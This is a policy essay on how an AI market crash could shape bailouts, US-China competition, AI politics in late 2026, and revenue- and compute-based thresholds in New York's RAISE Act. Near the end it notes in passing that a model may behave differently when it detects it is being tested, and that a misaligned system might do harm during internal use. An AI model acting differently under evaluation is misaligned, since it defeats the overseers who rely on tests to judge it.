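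Many Democrats want to rule out a rescue in advance. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) describes a nonbinding resolution that Greg Casar and Maxine Waters unveiled in the House of Representatives on October 28. Its text, submitted by Casar (2026), lists the ways a rescue could happen, including emergency Federal Reserve loans, government guarantees for companies' debts, and direct purchases of their shares. Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution in the Senate, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026).

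Casar wants insolvent AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy, in a way that promotes competition. Bankruptcy would wipe out shareholders, but somebody would still buy the chips and trained models, as investors bought Global Crossing's cables. Dividing the chips and models among several buyers would make it harder for one company to gain exclusive access to the best AI, but it could also leave more companies racing to build it.

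A government can help an industry without giving it cash. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which provide money or guarantees, and covert ones, which relax regulations, cut taxes or limit competition. They classify the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act as a covert bailout. The bill, which the Senate passed in November, would make data centres easier to build and supply with power. They also cite the US securities regulator's decision to exempt some data-centre debt from its usual rules, which makes risky loans easier to sell.

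Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer are campaigning against bailouts. A bill that speeds up construction would help a healthy industry as well as a failing one, and faster permits are of little use to a developer that cannot raise money to build. The exemption for data-centre debt comes closer to replacing lost funding, because it could attract lenders who would otherwise stay away.

In their most worrying example for safety, on November 12, with AI shares falling, the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Such help could keep a developer in business while making it less careful.

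Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reports that critics also saw a bailout in Trump's role in Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia. Shareholders gained as Nvidia's stock rose, but the government put no money into the company. The episode is better evidence that Trump wants to protect the industry than that he would spend government money to do so.

### Whether an American crash would help China

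Other countries might keep developing AI after an American crash. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes a scenario in which American developers run short of money, raise their prices and turn to military customers. Chinese developers, which have state investment and subsidies as well as private capital, offer cheap open-weight models to everyone else, especially in poorer countries. Each system a country builds on those models makes switching more expensive, so Chinese AI becomes the standard in much of the world. China might then be able to spy on users of these models or switch off their systems.

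The scenario starts from the claim that language models were reaching a plateau, but the results of 2026 are evidence against that. Without a plateau, a crash would have to come from debt, interest rates or competition, and American developers would still have better models to sell. They also might not raise prices, since OpenAI and Anthropic both cut theirs in the autumn of 2026. A company running out of cash might have to, though.

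China is also only partly protected from a crash. In the Bulletin article, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks China is less exposed because it invests more in using AI in factories, logistics and public services than in frontier models for their own sake. But she still expects a crash to "deflate some froth on both sides". Publicly traded developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai could lose investors' confidence too.

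US restrictions on advanced chips may hold Chinese developers back more than a lack of money does. Chatham House suggests that the US might tighten those restrictions after a crash, but it could also loosen them. If American customers stopped buying, Nvidia would have a stronger reason to lobby for sales to China. Trump already agreed in December 2025 to let it sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

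Even if China won most of the world's customers, it would not necessarily build the most capable AI. If Lee is right about its priorities, an American crash could leave fewer people working on frontier systems, and a very capable misaligned system might arrive later. Criminals could still use cheap Chinese models, and so could employers who want to replace staff. The danger from frontier systems would return sooner if China's government saw the crash as a chance to take the lead and paid for a much larger research programme.

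### Would weaker companies be easier to regulate?

In *Bubble Politics*, written soon after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that a crash would hurt AI policy more than AI. He expects some investments to fail even if AI transforms the world, because investors have made bets that cannot all pay off. For example, some are betting that a few countries will run AI for everyone, while others are betting that every country will build its own data centres. As it becomes clear which bets are wrong, those investments will fall in price, and nervous investors may sell their other AI investments too.

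Leicht thinks AI progress would continue after a crash, because developers had already secured most of the compute they needed for the next few years and many of their researchers don't work there for the money. But he expects that people who had won politicians' attention by predicting rapid progress would lose credibility, because politicians would treat the crash as proof that those predictions were wrong. Proposals to prevent catastrophes would suffer especially, since they depend on politicians believing the boldest forecasts. Populists would have an excuse to ignore the experts and attack the industry instead. He advises advocates to say little after a crash and return when interest revives.

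A LessWrong post from about spring 2025, *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, argues that a crash would be an opportunity to restrict AI companies. Companies short of money would find it harder to resist restrictions, journalists would become more hostile to them, and the public would be angry about the waste. It argues that acting after a crash would be better than waiting for an AI disaster to change people's minds, because AI might by that point be too capable to restrain, and governments do not always act sensibly after a disaster.

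Both predict that people will ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash. The post proposes relying on other grievances instead, through a coalition that might include artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists and religious groups. Their disagreement is about whether a movement with those concerns would produce rules that reduce catastrophic risk.

Some government measures could reduce catastrophic risk even if they were adopted for other reasons. A town that blocks a data centre because of its water use slows the growth of compute as much as one that does so for fear of superintelligence, unless the company builds somewhere else. Rules that protect jobs would directly weaken the pressures behind gradual disempowerment. But neither measure would make a developer test its models properly or report how it uses them internally, and many of the dangers from a misaligned system would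 remain.

Readers of the post also questioned whether a crash would weaken developers much. One pointed out that a developer can cut its research spending quickly, whereas data centre owners need years of use to recover their costs. A crash could therefore hurt cloud companies more than developers. The post's author accepted this, and worried that researchers who no longer had to release products might use the cheap chips to invent more efficient kinds of AI. Another reader noted that Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk could rescue the developers they back.

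### The politics of late 2026

Events in the autumn of 2026 partly tested both arguments. Chip shares fell by more than a third from their June record, but politicians kept worrying about what AI could do. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. According to Transformer, campaign groups that favour AI safety did well in the elections and the industry's groups did poorly, although AI seems to have decided few races.

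Transformer also counts three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

This is evidence against the idea that falling share prices alone discredit warnings about AI. It does not test Leicht's main claim, because his argument depends on politicians thinking that AI has failed, and models were visibly improving at the time. A crash that came after AI capabilities fell short of expectations would be a fairer test.

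He may also have misjudged the left, which he thought would reject the premise that AI is advancing quickly. Some politicians apparently believe that AI is both a bad investment and a danger to humanity. Schiff is preparing a resolution against bailouts and a bill to control advanced models. Casar called AI a bubble in his resolution, but he and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence.

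Leicht's prediction about populism looks more accurate. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in 10 states on November 3. Opponents mostly cited electricity bills, water and pollution. The votes also fit the LessWrong post's idea of a broad coalition, but the companies were not weak at the time, and Anthropic's record share sale came later that month.

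Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer write that the White House's concessions to the AI industry accelerated in November, when investors were selling AI shares. That suggests a crash could lead to looser rules, especially when the industry supports so much of the stock market. But the industry's allies also wanted to act before the new Congress met in January, so they might have hurried if share prices had been rising too. Even after January, a federal law will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

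AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes state laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. California's has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. On November 17, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce that state's law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

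### Rules that depend on revenue or compute

A crash could change which companies these laws cover. Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the strictest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California uses the same thresholds.

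Suppose a developer that has trained such a model loses more than half its customers in 2027 and then recovers.

| | Revenue | Large developer under New York's law? |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $900 million | Law not yet in force |
| 2027 | $400 million | Yes, because of its 2026 revenue |
| 2028 | $700 million | No, because of its 2027 revenue |
| 2029 | $700 million | Yes, because of its 2028 revenue |

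In 2028 the developer would not have to publish a safety framework, register with the state, or send regulators regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of AI. It would still have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

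The leading companies are in no danger of dropping out this way. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic has sales of about $68 billion a year and would have to lose more than 99% of them. The gap matters more for a company that never planned to sell much. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. If a company like that trained a powerful model and used it only for research, New York would not require summaries of the risks, even though a misaligned system might first do harm during internal use.

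New York's original law would have covered such a company even after it lost customers, because coverage depended on past spending. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended version also dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, along with a requirement for yearly independent audits.

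What happens to a struggling developer also affects whether the law applies. If Google or Amazon bought control of it, the buyer's revenue would count and the developer would be "large" again. If a government agency took over the work, the agency would be exempt, because the law's definition of a developer includes only nongovernmental organisations. A government takeover could therefore keep a dangerous project funded while exempting it from the state's safety rules.

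Compute thresholds have a different weakness, in that they may exclude models as dangerous as those they cover. By Kaplan's figures, New York's threshold leaves out most of the Claude models released in 2026. If methods improve sixfold in a year, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> calculations at the start of the year will need only about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> by the end. A crash that forced developers to economise would push more of them below the threshold.

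Rules based on capability avoid both problems. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a model is capable enough to need extra rules if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities are comparable. A developer's losses don't affect that judgment. But someone has to test the model, which may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

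Testing also costs money, and regulators may depend on the industry to fund it. New York will charge large developers a proportional share of the cost of running its new office. If a crash reduced five equal contributors to two, each would have to pay half the cost instead of a fifth, at a time when they could least afford it.
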